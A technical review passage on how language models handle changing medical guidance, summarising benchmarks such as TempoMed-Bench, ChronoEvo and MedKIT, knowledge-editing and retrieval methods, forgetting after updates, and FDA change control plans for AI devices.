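Single recommendations can change much sooner. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, tracked 1,182 recommendations that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issued between March 2020 and August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, and the median drug recommendation 335 days. Whole NICE guidelines ordinarily last about five years. COVID-19 was an extreme case, and 163 of the 954 changes were minor, such as a new link or clearer wording.

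Some changes overturn an established practice. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials published between 2003 and 2017 and found 396 in which a practice already in use was no better than an older or simpler one. That is 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists 64 reversals among 1,542 randomised trials from 2009 to 2018, or 4%. These percentages don't measure the share of all medical practices that fail, because researchers tend to test the practices they doubt and leading journals favour surprising results.

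In *PrimeKG-CL*, Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the triples in a biomedical knowledge graph from June 2021 with those in a version they rebuilt from its sources as of July 2023. Of the original 8,100,498 triples, 889,012 (11%) were missing from the later version and 7,211,486 remained. The later version also had 5,830,243 new triples, which made up 45% of its total.

These totals don't show how fast treatment advice changes. The largest share of the additions describes what genes do. Radwan and colleagues also couldn't query several drug databases again, mostly because of their licences, so relations from those sources appear unchanged whether or not the databases changed. Five relation types for drug interactions disappeared because a source had retired its vocabulary, not because of new evidence. A hospital would most want to know the rate of change for drugs, but the comparison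 is least informative about them.

### Forgetting only what has been withdrawn

When a medical recommendation is withdrawn, most related facts usually remain true. Some doctors used to treat colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver by infusing fluorouracil and folinic acid (leucovorin) into the liver's artery. In a 2003 trial of this practice, one of the 396 reversals, median survival was 14.7 months with the arterial infusion and 14.8 months when patients received the drugs through a vein. A model should therefore stop recommending the arterial infusion but keep recommending the drugs and retain information about their side effects. These facts share a subject, so a weight edit to one could easily damage the others.

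The model should also retain the withdrawn advice as history, because a doctor reading a patient's record from 2002 may need to know why a colleague chose the artery.

The usual measures of forgetting count any lost answer as a failure, even if it is outdated. In the test set that Radwan and colleagues drew from the 2021 graph, 1,443,243 triples were still valid in 2023 and 176,856 were not. A model that updated perfectly would therefore appear to have forgotten 11% of its old answers, while one that learned nothing new could score 100%. To avoid this problem, the researchers score the valid and outdated triples separately.

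The test used graph embeddings, not language models. After training on later data, the DistMult embedding scored about 11 times as high on valid triples as on withdrawn ones. RotatE, which was more accurate overall, scored the two groups almost the same. DistMult appears to have correctly forgotten the withdrawn triples, but they may have been harder to predict from the start. Hospitals could test a language model in the same way, with one set of questions about withdrawn advice and another about related advice that is still valid.

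### Do models remember old findings better?

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested what models answer without any update. They collected 16,501 abstracts of systematic reviews published from 2000 to January 2024 by Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in such reviews. A language model turned each abstract into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of those. For example, in 2011 there was not enough information on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children, but by 2019 the evidence supported a small benefit.

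Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory. They gave the outdated verdict between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time, and a model that always answered "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time, because that was the most common old verdict. The models also scored poorly against the latest verdicts. This is better evidence that they knew little about these questions than that they had memorised the old answers.

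The decline over time across the full set of questions is more convincing. The five models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Most of the reviews were published early enough to have been in the models' training data, so the training cutoff can't explain the whole decline. Vladika and colleagues suspect that older findings have had more time to spread across the web. The titles of older reviews do appear more often in OLMo 2's training text, which is public.

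### Do models reject outdated advice?

A doctor may also quote an old rule and ask whether it applies. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called ConflictMedQA. The researchers took 195 recommendations from the diabetes and HIV guidelines that were current in February 2025 and wrote an incompatible "outdated" version of each, for example by changing a diagnostic threshold or replacing a drug class. They used a language model to place each current and outdated version in 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290, and asked seven models to endorse or reject the advice.

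GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 40% of the altered advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Ministral-8B rejected the most altered advice, 80%, but judging by its overall score, it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice. The models seem to differ mainly in how readily they endorse advice. GPT-4o had the best average of the two rates, 65%, while a model that endorsed everything would get 50%.

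Wu and colleagues also looked at pairs where a model endorsed at least one of the two versions, and counted how often it endorsed both. For changes in the choice of treatment, this happened in 53% of these pairs on average.

The researchers invented the outdated versions, so no model can have learned them as former guidance. The benchmark therefore measures how easily a model accepts plausible but wrong advice. Accepting such advice is itself a danger, but the results provide little evidence about memory.

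Adding the current guidance to the prompt didn't always help. For each scenario, a retriever chose two of the 195 current recommendations, and its choices included the right one 92% of the time. All the models tested then endorsed more of the current advice, but Llama-3-8B also endorsed both the old and current versions more often, in 70% of cases, up from 45%. The two versions share most of their words, so a small model may take the retrieved text as support for either one. Combining retrieval with further training reduced this to 26%.

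### Do models know when advice was valid?

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions based on real revisions to medical guidelines and built from more than 20,000 guideline articles. The options for each question are the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

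One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline she isn't obese, because the threshold is 25. The 2024 guideline also uses waist measurement and organ damage, so the correct answer is that she has clinical obesity.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each chose the current recommendation in 71% of cases. GPT-5 chose the old one in 15% and GPT-4.1 in 17%. Llama-3.1-8B chose the current one in 55% and the old one in 25%. Accuracy declined steadily as guidelines got more recent, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended.

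The researchers then changed only the year in the question, so the old recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. Access to search tools made a modest difference in most cases.

| Model and search system | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
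| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

These scores appear to exclude invalid and "I don't know" answers, which would explain why they are higher than 71%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues describe, the search found the right guideline, but a web search had added documents that conflicted with it.

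Models may have been able to guess some answers from the wording of the options. In a sample question on safety checklists for radiotherapy, the current recommendation is the longest option and includes the most safeguards, so a model could pick it without knowing the guideline. One example isn't enough to tell how common this is, but if many questions are like it, that would help explain why accuracy didn't drop sharply at the training cutoff and why models did so badly when the old recommendation was correct.

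In a further test, the models had to say whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew the history would switch from the old to the new in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and 78% of its answer patterns fitted no consistent account. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 55 revisions. The scoring is also harsh, because a model must agree with the old recommendation even in years before any guideline contained it. But GPT-5 put the change in a clearly wrong year more often (5.5%) than in the right one.

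### ChronoEvo: the new guidance is in the prompt

None of these tests show what a model does when it is given the correct new guidance. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues studied this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), using ChronoEvo, a benchmark they introduced in October 2026. They started from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had collected, kept only direct revisions of the same guideline, and used GPT-5 to extract and verify each change in a recommendation.

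The result was 1,709 changes of 12 kinds. There were 541 additions, 75 removals and 73 replacements. Another 177 changes were in diagnosis, 164 in procedure, 152 in dose or schedule, 149 in the strength or certainty of the advice, 116 in a threshold, and 76 in monitoring. Of the rest, 104 extended the advice to more patients, 65 restricted it to fewer, and 17 were of other kinds.

The models answered under three conditions.

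- **Closed-book:** the model receives only the clinical topic and has to give the current recommendation.
- **Prior-only:** it also receives the old recommendation and its year.
- **Full evidence:** it receives the old recommendation and supporting text from the new guideline, with both years, and has to update the recommendation.

A first, automatic measure compared the words of the answer with those of the new recommendation. It uses F1, a score for word overlap between 0 and 1:

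$$G = \mathrm{F1}(\text{answer}, \text{new}) - \mathrm{F1}(\text{old}, \text{new}).$$

If $G$ is positive, the answer is closer to the new recommendation than the old recommendation was. With full evidence, $G$ was positive for 90.2% of the answers from Qwen3-4B, the study's main model. But an answer can share nearly all its words with the new recommendation and still omit the condition that determines who the recommendation applies to.

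GPT-5 therefore graded the full-evidence answers on three points. An answer recognises the revision if it reflects the main direction of the change, and it is clinically correct if it is consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporates the revision only if it includes every clinically important part, such as the patient group, threshold, dose, schedule and strength of the advice.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
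|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
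| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which is 20 points even for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some gap was inevitable because full incorporation is a much stricter standard than recognition. The middle column is more worrying for a hospital, because even the best model gave clinically wrong advice for 8.4% of the revisions with the relevant text in its prompt. Medical training didn't solve the problem, as MedGemma-27B was no better than general models of similar size.

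The instructions asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which may explain part of the incompleteness. Qwen3-4B was less likely to include everything when the new recommendation was long.

### Which revisions cause the most trouble?

Replacements had the lowest rate of full incorporation. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%. It fully incorporated 72.0% of removals, where it has nothing new to describe. This difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking is still uncertain, because there were only 73 replacements and 75 removals, and there was no clear difference across all 12 kinds of change together.

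Incomplete answers usually left out part of the new recommendation. Qwen3-4B gave incomplete answers 41.5% of the time but wrongly kept outdated content only 5.9% of the time. It did so most often when the guideline had changed the strength of its advice (10.7%) or extended it to more patients (10.6%), and least often when the guideline had added advice (3.0%), since there was little old advice to keep. The prompt also included the old recommendation, so the model may have taken the outdated content from there rather than from its training.

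Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B explicitly to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, as we would expect if most of the problem is omission.

### How often is an incomplete answer wrong?

GPT-5 helped to build the benchmark and also graded the answers, so its mistakes could have affected both the benchmark and the grades. As a check, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon graded 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 277 answers recognised the revision, 156 fully incorporated it and 238 were clinically correct.

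Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 (42%) were clinically wrong, and the other 83 were consistent with the new guidance. Only one complete answer was clinically wrong, bringing the total to 62.

The physicians judged that 52.0% of the answers fully incorporated the revision, while GPT-5 had judged that 57.3% of the same answers did, so the published rates for the 14 models may be slightly too high. The 42% is only a rough estimate because the sample deliberately overrepresented some kinds of revision, such as replacements, and two surgeons can't represent every specialty.

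### A revision worked through

One revision in TempoMed-Bench shows how an incomplete answer could mislead a doctor. It concerns patients with localised rectal cancer who have treatment before surgery (neoadjuvant therapy). In some of these patients, doctors then find no remaining tumour (a clinical complete response). Under a "watch-and-wait" strategy, these patients have regular checks instead of an operation.

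A Spanish guideline from 2021 didn't formally recommend watch-and-wait, reserving it for clinical trials and for individual patients selected by a team of specialists. The 2025 version recommends presenting it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, because their cancer outcomes are comparable to those after surgery.

Suppose a doctor asks a model for the current advice and the prompt contains both versions. These are invented answers, with the grades they would probably get.

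| Answer | Recognised? | Clinically correct? | Fully incorporated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After neoadjuvant therapy, present watch-and-wait as an option if the patient has a well-documented complete response. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watch-and-wait is now an option after neoadjuvant therapy for localised rectal cancer. | Yes | No | No |
| Patients with a well-documented complete response should have watch-and-wait instead of surgery. | Yes | No | No |
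| Watch-and-wait is now an option after a well-documented complete response, within a clinical trial. | Yes | No | No |

The second answer omits the requirement for a complete response. A doctor who followed it might offer to postpone surgery for a patient who still has a tumour. The bare triple (rectal cancer, managed by, watch-and-wait) would lead to the same mistake. The third answer turns an option into an instruction, so a patient who would prefer surgery might not hear that it is still available. The fourth keeps a restriction from 2021, and a patient outside a trial could have an operation without learning that there was an alternative.

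All three faulty answers reflect the 2025 change, so a doctor who checked only for that change would accept them. Showing the relevant sentence from the guideline next to each answer would make the error easy to spot.

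## Can medical facts be updated in a model without harm?

Even when ChronoEvo put the new guidance in the prompt, models left parts of it out. Writing new medical facts into a model is harder, and every method tested so far either fails to make the facts usable or damages something else. The most detailed evidence comes from MedKIT, the benchmark that supplied the FULV example.

### How MedKIT tests an update

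Thede and colleagues took their facts from the cancer database HemOnc.org. The full benchmark has 6,196 comparisons from studies published between 1960 and 2026, covering 2,135 regimens and 329 conditions. The main experiments used the 283 comparisons from 2025 onward, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. They applied these updates in date order in 48 weekly batches, with a median of four each.

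The study tested 12 methods on five models with four or eight billion weights: Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, and medical versions of Gemma and Llama. Each update came with five kinds of question, shown here for the FULV record.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct recall | On disease-free survival, is FULV superior or inferior to IFL as adjuvant treatment for colon cancer, or is there no difference? |
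| Rewording | The same question in other words |
| Reversed comparison | The same question about IFL compared with FULV |
| Reasoning | Compare the two regimens on this measure in your own words |
| Treatment advice | Describe a treatment for colon cancer in the adjuvant setting |

The first three kinds of question have answers of one or two words. For the last two, reasoning and treatment advice, GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Before any update, the models scored 35, 41 and 40 on the first three kinds, not far above guessing. They scored 67 on reasoning and 47 on treatment advice, where vague or partly right answers earn some credit.

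The table shows the change in points after the updates, averaged over the five models. The averages come from the full results, which are more favorable to LoRA training than the summary in the paper's main text.

| Family | Method | Direct recall | Rewording | Reversed | Reasoning | Treatment advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing | AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
| Weight editing | MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
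| Added memory | GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Added memory | WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Added memory | MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| Added memory | IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| LoRA training | Plain LoRA | +51 | +39 | +20 | −3 | −1 |
| LoRA training | O-LoRA | +63 | +50 | +25 | −2 | 0 |
| LoRA training | SEEKR | +64 | +51 | +27 | −1 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Word matching (BM25) | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
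| Retrieval | Vector matching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right evidence supplied | The comparison itself | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |
| Right evidence supplied | The trial's abstract | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |

The twelfth method, in which the model writes its own search query and can search a second time, did about as well as the other retrieval methods. The last two rows, which are not update methods, show what the models could do when the researchers put the right evidence in the prompt.

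With the comparison in the prompt, the models answered about 95% of the direct questions correctly but only about 56% of the reversed ones. They may have done little more than copy the verdict, because copying still gives the right answer to a reversed question when the verdict is "no difference", as it is in 43% of the full benchmark. LoRA training with SEEKR did better on the reversed questions, at about 67%.

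The two weight editors reduced the reasoning score from 67 to about 8. A score that low means most answers contradicted the evidence or made no sense, and Thede and colleagues list degraded text among the failures they saw.

### Why treatment advice did not improve

The updates teach the model a verdict on two named treatments. The treatment advice question names neither of them, so if the model stores facts as key-value pairs, the question may never produce the key for the new fact. Methods with an added memory have the same problem, because they use a stored fact only when the question resembles the one used for the edit.

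But missing names can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning question names both treatments, the disease and the outcome measure, and its scores didn't rise either. Asking for a free-text answer was enough to lose the benefit of the update. The problem also occurs outside cancer. On the Wikidata facts in WikiBigEdit, SEEKR raised direct recall by 42 points and accuracy on reworded questions by 20, but accuracy on questions that need several facts fell by 2.

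The treatment advice test can also give good advice a neutral score. An answer that provides no evidence either way about the two treatments gets 3 out of 5, which converts to 50, close to the average of 47 before any update. A model that recommends a third regimen for colon cancer would get this score, though its advice might be good, since knowing that FULV is inferior to IFL doesn't make IFL the best choice. A flat score therefore shows that the new comparison had little effect on the advice, not that the advice was wrong. The large gains with the right evidence may be partly due to the prompt, which named the two treatments the judge was looking for.

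The rating doesn't cover doses, contraindications or safety. Two clinicians who rated 100 answers agreed less about treatment advice (rank correlation 0.62) than about written comparisons (0.76).

### Why retrieval gained so little

The retrieval methods searched a collection of trial abstracts that held all the evidence from before 2025 and grew with each batch. They put the three best matches in the prompt, but the right abstract was often not among them.

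| Kind of question | Word matching found it | Vector matching found it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 40% | 27% |
| Rewording | 49% | 33% |
| Reversed comparison | 40% | 29% |
| Reasoning | 32% | 35% |
| Treatment advice | 0% | 3% |

For direct recall, these misses can account for the small gain. Putting the right abstract in the prompt raises accuracy by 28 points, and word matching finds that abstract 40% of the time, so we would expect a gain of about $0.40 \times 28 \approx 11$ points, which matches the measured gain of 11.

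The same calculation predicts a gain of about 9 points on each of the other two short-answer questions, but retrieval produced no gain on either. Thede and colleagues conclude that the search is sensitive to wording, but word matching found the right abstract more often for reworded questions than for the original ones. Something else must have cancelled the benefit, and the results don't show what.

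Small models also have trouble using abstracts. Even with the right abstract in the prompt, the models answered only about 63% of the direct questions correctly. They sometimes found the trial result but couldn't work out from it how treatment 1 compared with treatment 2. Storing that comparison next to the abstract should help, since the models did far better on direct questions when they had it.

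For treatment advice, the failed search may be avoidable. The question gives a condition and a setting, and every record in the database lists both, so a program could look up records by those two fields instead of comparing text. The benchmark has 649 pairs of condition and setting, with about ten comparisons per pair, which would easily fit in a prompt. None of the 12 methods works this way, so nobody knows how well the models would use ten comparisons at once.

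### What the updates damaged

After every second batch, the researchers also retested a sample of earlier updates. The first two columns below combine direct, reworded and reversed questions. The third covers a different condition in the same group of cancers, and the last shows the average loss on tests of general competence.

| Method | Newest updates | Earlier updates | Nearby cancer facts | General competence lost |
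|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −14 | −19 | −38 | 78.7% |
| MEMIT | +11 | −3 | −27 | 35.5% |
| GRACE | +11 | +13 | 0 | 3.6% |
| WISE | +8 | 0 | 0 | 10.2% |
| MEMOIR | +47 | +17 | +2 | 4.6% |
| IKE | +19 | +2 | +1 | 0 (assumed) |
| Plain LoRA | +39 | +16 | −6 | 5.3% |
| O-LoRA | +49 | +21 | −6 | 5.1% |
| SEEKR | +51 | +30 | −4 | 3.5% |
| Word matching | +4 | +2 | 0 | 0 (assumed) |
| Vector matching | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 (assumed) |

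SEEKR, which replays old examples, kept the most but still lost about 20 of its 51 points, while MEMOIR lost 30 of its 47. These losses came from fewer than 300 updates, a small number for a medical database.

LoRA training affected scores on nearby cancer facts very differently across models, which the averages don't show. The scores changed by less than two points in four of the five models, but fell by 21 to 31 points in Bio-Medical-Llama, depending on the version. Medical training therefore didn't protect that model, and a hospital couldn't assume that a method is safe for one model because it is safe for another.

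AlphaEdit did surprisingly badly, given that it still worked after thousands of edits in other studies. The settings may be part of the reason. Thede and colleagues had to adapt the method to chat prompts and longer answers, and for Llama 3.1 8B they found no setting that kept damage to nearby facts within their limit.

The calculation behind the last column counts every decline but treats every improvement as zero, so random variation alone would produce a small loss. The zeros for IKE and retrieval are assumptions based on the fact that these methods don't change the weights, but irrelevant text in a prompt can still make an answer worse.

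### Forgetting is worst close to the new facts

*Investigating and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Medical Knowledge Injection* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that fine-tuning on medical facts mostly damages knowledge close to those facts in meaning or topic and hardly affects unrelated knowledge. The paper calls this proximity-dependent forgetting, which the interference explanation predicts.

Losing facts closely related to an update is especially harmful for doctors. If a hospital updates a model with new evidence on one colon cancer regimen, its doctors will also ask the model about other colon cancer regimens, and a broad medical exam could miss errors in those answers.

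The proposed remedy, InternAL, is a form of replay that needs no old training data. Before training, it uses the new facts to generate questions on closely related topics and collects the model's answers. It then adds these answers to the training data, so that the model also trains on its existing knowledge of those topics. This greatly reduced the forgetting of related facts in LLaMA and Qwen models, which still learned the new facts well.

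When an update corrects outdated guidance on one regimen, the model's answers about similar regimens may be out of date too, and InternAL would reinforce them by training the model on them. Checking the generated answers against the current knowledge graph before training would reduce this risk.

A subject's closeness to the training material doesn't always predict how much of it a model forgets. Narula, Sharma and colleagues, in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam questions and tested it on all 57 MMLU subjects. When the LoRA rank was below a threshold, the model forgot roughly the same amount in every subject. Above the threshold, it forgot most in subjects close to the training material.

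In one study, replaying examples generated by the model itself reduced forgetting more than replaying real ones. The forgetting score was 0.352 without replay, 0.142 with 100 real examples, and 0.070 with 100 model-generated examples. Accuracy on the medical exam was between 77.5% and 78.5% in all three cases, so replay did not measurably reduce it. The result comes from one model and one training set, and several planned checks have not yet been done.

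### Editors built for medicine

In 2024, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models*, introduced MedLaSA, the first editing method designed for medical models. It combines LoRA with causal tracing, scaling the LoRA addition in each layer $l$ by that layer's traced effect on the fact:

$$h^l = W_0^l x + \frac{\alpha^l}{r^l} B^l A^l x.$$

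Here $W_0^l$ is the frozen original matrix, $B^lA^l$ is the trained addition, $\alpha^l$ is its strength for this fact and $r^l$ is its rank. A reworded question should produce nearly the same pattern of strengths as the original, so the edit still applies, but the pattern for an unrelated question should differ, which weakens the addition in the layers where the edit is stored.

MedLaSA assumes that tracing shows where to edit the model, but experiments by Hase and colleagues cast doubt on this. Tracing also takes a separate run of the model for every combination of token and layer, which would be slow to repeat for each new question. MedLaSA handles one edit at a time, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

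In *MedREK*, Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) retrieve the new fact instead of changing the model's weights. They found that medical facts are unusually easy to confuse because so many share the same wording. For example, RECIPE, an earlier retrieval method, retrieved a fact about camostat when asked which drug interacts with clofedanol. In larger batches of edits, up to 51% of RECIPE's stored keys were very similar to at least one other key.

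MedREK changes two things. It builds the key of a stored fact from the subject and relation only, so the answer can't distort the match, and it processes keys and questions with the same small network, so that a matching pair ends up close together. It retrieves the best match only if

$$z_q \cdot z_k > z_q \cdot z_{\text{pt}},$$

where $z_q$ represents the question, $z_k$ the stored key and $z_{\text{pt}}$ a learned reference vector. Otherwise the model answers as usual. The retrieved fact enters the prompt as three to eight vectors instead of words.

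Xia and colleagues tested it on MedVersa, which covers 20 medical subjects. These are the results for Meditron-7B, a medical model.

| Method | Edits at once | New fact | Rewording | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLaSA | 1 | 74.3% | 71.6% | 87.0% |
| MEMIT | 1 | 70.0% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| MedREK | 1 | 74.5% | 70.5% | 100.0% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |
| RECIPE | 100 | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
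| MedREK | 100 | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |

MedREK performs well, but the unrelated questions used to test it can be very easy to distinguish from the edits. In the sample record, the edit concerns the treatment of an enzyme deficiency, and the unrelated question is about when infants start to move purposefully. A second test set, MedCF++, includes unrelated questions worded similarly to the edits. On that set, MedREK kept about 97% of the answers after 100 edits, compared with about 72% for RECIPE.

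Even when the right fact was retrieved, the model did not always use it. On MedCF++, MedREK retrieved the correct fact for 99.7% of the edited questions, but the model gave the new answer to only 78% of them. These tests use deliberately false answers as targets, so edits can introduce false medical facts as readily as true ones.

### Editing with an explanation

*Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an edited model can apply a medical fact to a new patient. Its benchmark, MedEditBench, uses exam questions that the model answers wrongly unaided but correctly when given a reference text. The edited model then answers the same question, a question that applies the fact to a new clinical scenario, and unrelated questions it answered correctly before the edit. The table shows results for single edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B on one of the two exams.

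| Method | Edited question | New scenario | Old answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| GRACE | 36.0% | 29.2% | 80.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

These scores are worse than they look, because the exam questions have four options, and a model that abandoned its old wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. However, the last column may overstate the forgetting. GRACE normally leaves unrelated answers unchanged, yet it appears to lose a fifth of them here, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the edit.

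The remedy is to edit an explanation into the model instead of a bare answer. The model receives the question, the correct answer and the reference text, and writes out the reasoning that leads to the answer. This reasoning becomes the target of the edit, whichever editing method is used. The change improved the methods' average performance by 7.7% on the larger LLaMA model, 11.3% on the smaller one and 6.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the finding by O'Neill and colleagues that a model uses a fact better after training on text that includes the fact's consequences.

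Repeated edits can still damage a model. After 50 edits with MEMIT, both LLaMA models tested scored zero on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test, and some of their output was random punctuation. The choice of editing method mattered much more than whether the edits used answers or explanations.

AlphaEdit seemed safe by comparison, but it still damaged medical knowledge. After 100 edits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the medical subjects of MMLU had dropped by 28.3%, even though it did slightly better than before in mathematics (83.6%, up from 81.9%) and general knowledge. In the larger LLaMA model, accuracy dropped by 9.5% on the medical subjects and 3.3% on the others. The damage was again greatest in the subjects closest to the edited facts, so someone who checked only general ability would have missed it.

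### Training on contrasting cases

Training data can also make the difference between old and new guidance explicit. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) searched current American cancer guidelines for recommendations that Qwen3-4B rejected. For each one, they recorded the current recommendation, the model's alternative and the clinical difference between them. They then turned this material into four kinds of exam question and trained a separate copy of the model on each kind.

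The best format was the extended matching question, in which several patients share one list of options. In the rectal cancer example from the previous section, one patient's tumour could have disappeared after treatment while another patient still has one, and the options could include surgery and watch-and-wait. To match each patient to the right option, the model has to learn which patients the new advice applies to. A question about a single patient provides less contrast between patients who should and shouldn't get the new treatment.

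The main test, SEER-Bench, has 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry, and the model must identify the stage of each cancer. HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks from real clinicians' chats, tests whether the model has kept its broader medical ability.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Stage and reasons correct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
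| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Multiple answers | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-8B, where extended matching raised the staging score from 58.0% to 65.2%. The table also shows that basic retrieval cut the HealthBench score by more than a quarter, which contradicts MedKIT's assumption that retrieval does no harm.

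It's less certain that the model learned the changes themselves. With extended matching, accuracy on a set of liver cancer questions rose from 63.1% to 82.1%, even though the guideline those questions were based on had not changed. So part of the benefit probably comes from extra practice with cancer cases. Training another copy of the model on unchanged guidance would show how much of the benefit comes from practice.

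An outdated test can make a model seem to have forgotten facts that it has updated. After training, the model's score on an old set of lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, but the answer key was largely out of date, so updated answers were marked wrong. On the current lung cancer cases in SEER-Bench, the score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

All of this work concerns text. Some newer benchmarks test edits to models that read medical images, for example by checking whether correcting an answer about one X-ray changes the answers about others.

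### What regulators ask when a model changes

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A significant change to such a device normally needs a new review, but FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 describes an alternative for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing future changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

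A plan has three parts.

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, which have to keep the device within its intended use.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria set in advance, and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

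The guidance's structure fits knowledge editing, though it wasn't written for that purpose. For example, a plan could cover weekly updates of treatment comparisons from a named database, and the protocol would then have to specify the tests. The experiments above suggest what the tests should include.

| Test | Failure it would need to catch |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' own questions, with free-text answers | LoRA training raised direct recall by 51 to 64 points but did not improve treatment advice |
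| Reversed comparisons | Models with the right comparison in the prompt answered only about 56% correctly |
| All earlier updates, after every batch | MEMOIR lost 30 of the 47 points it had gained |
| Facts close to the update | Qwen2.5-7B lost 28.3% on medical subjects but nothing in mathematics |
| The exact model in use | LoRA training harmed nearby facts in one of five models |
| Clinical tasks unrelated to the update | Basic retrieval lowered the HealthBench score from 0.247 to 0.177 |
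| A check of what the search returned | Word matching never found the right abstract for treatment advice |

The answer key needs updating along with the model, or the test will reward the version that learned nothing.

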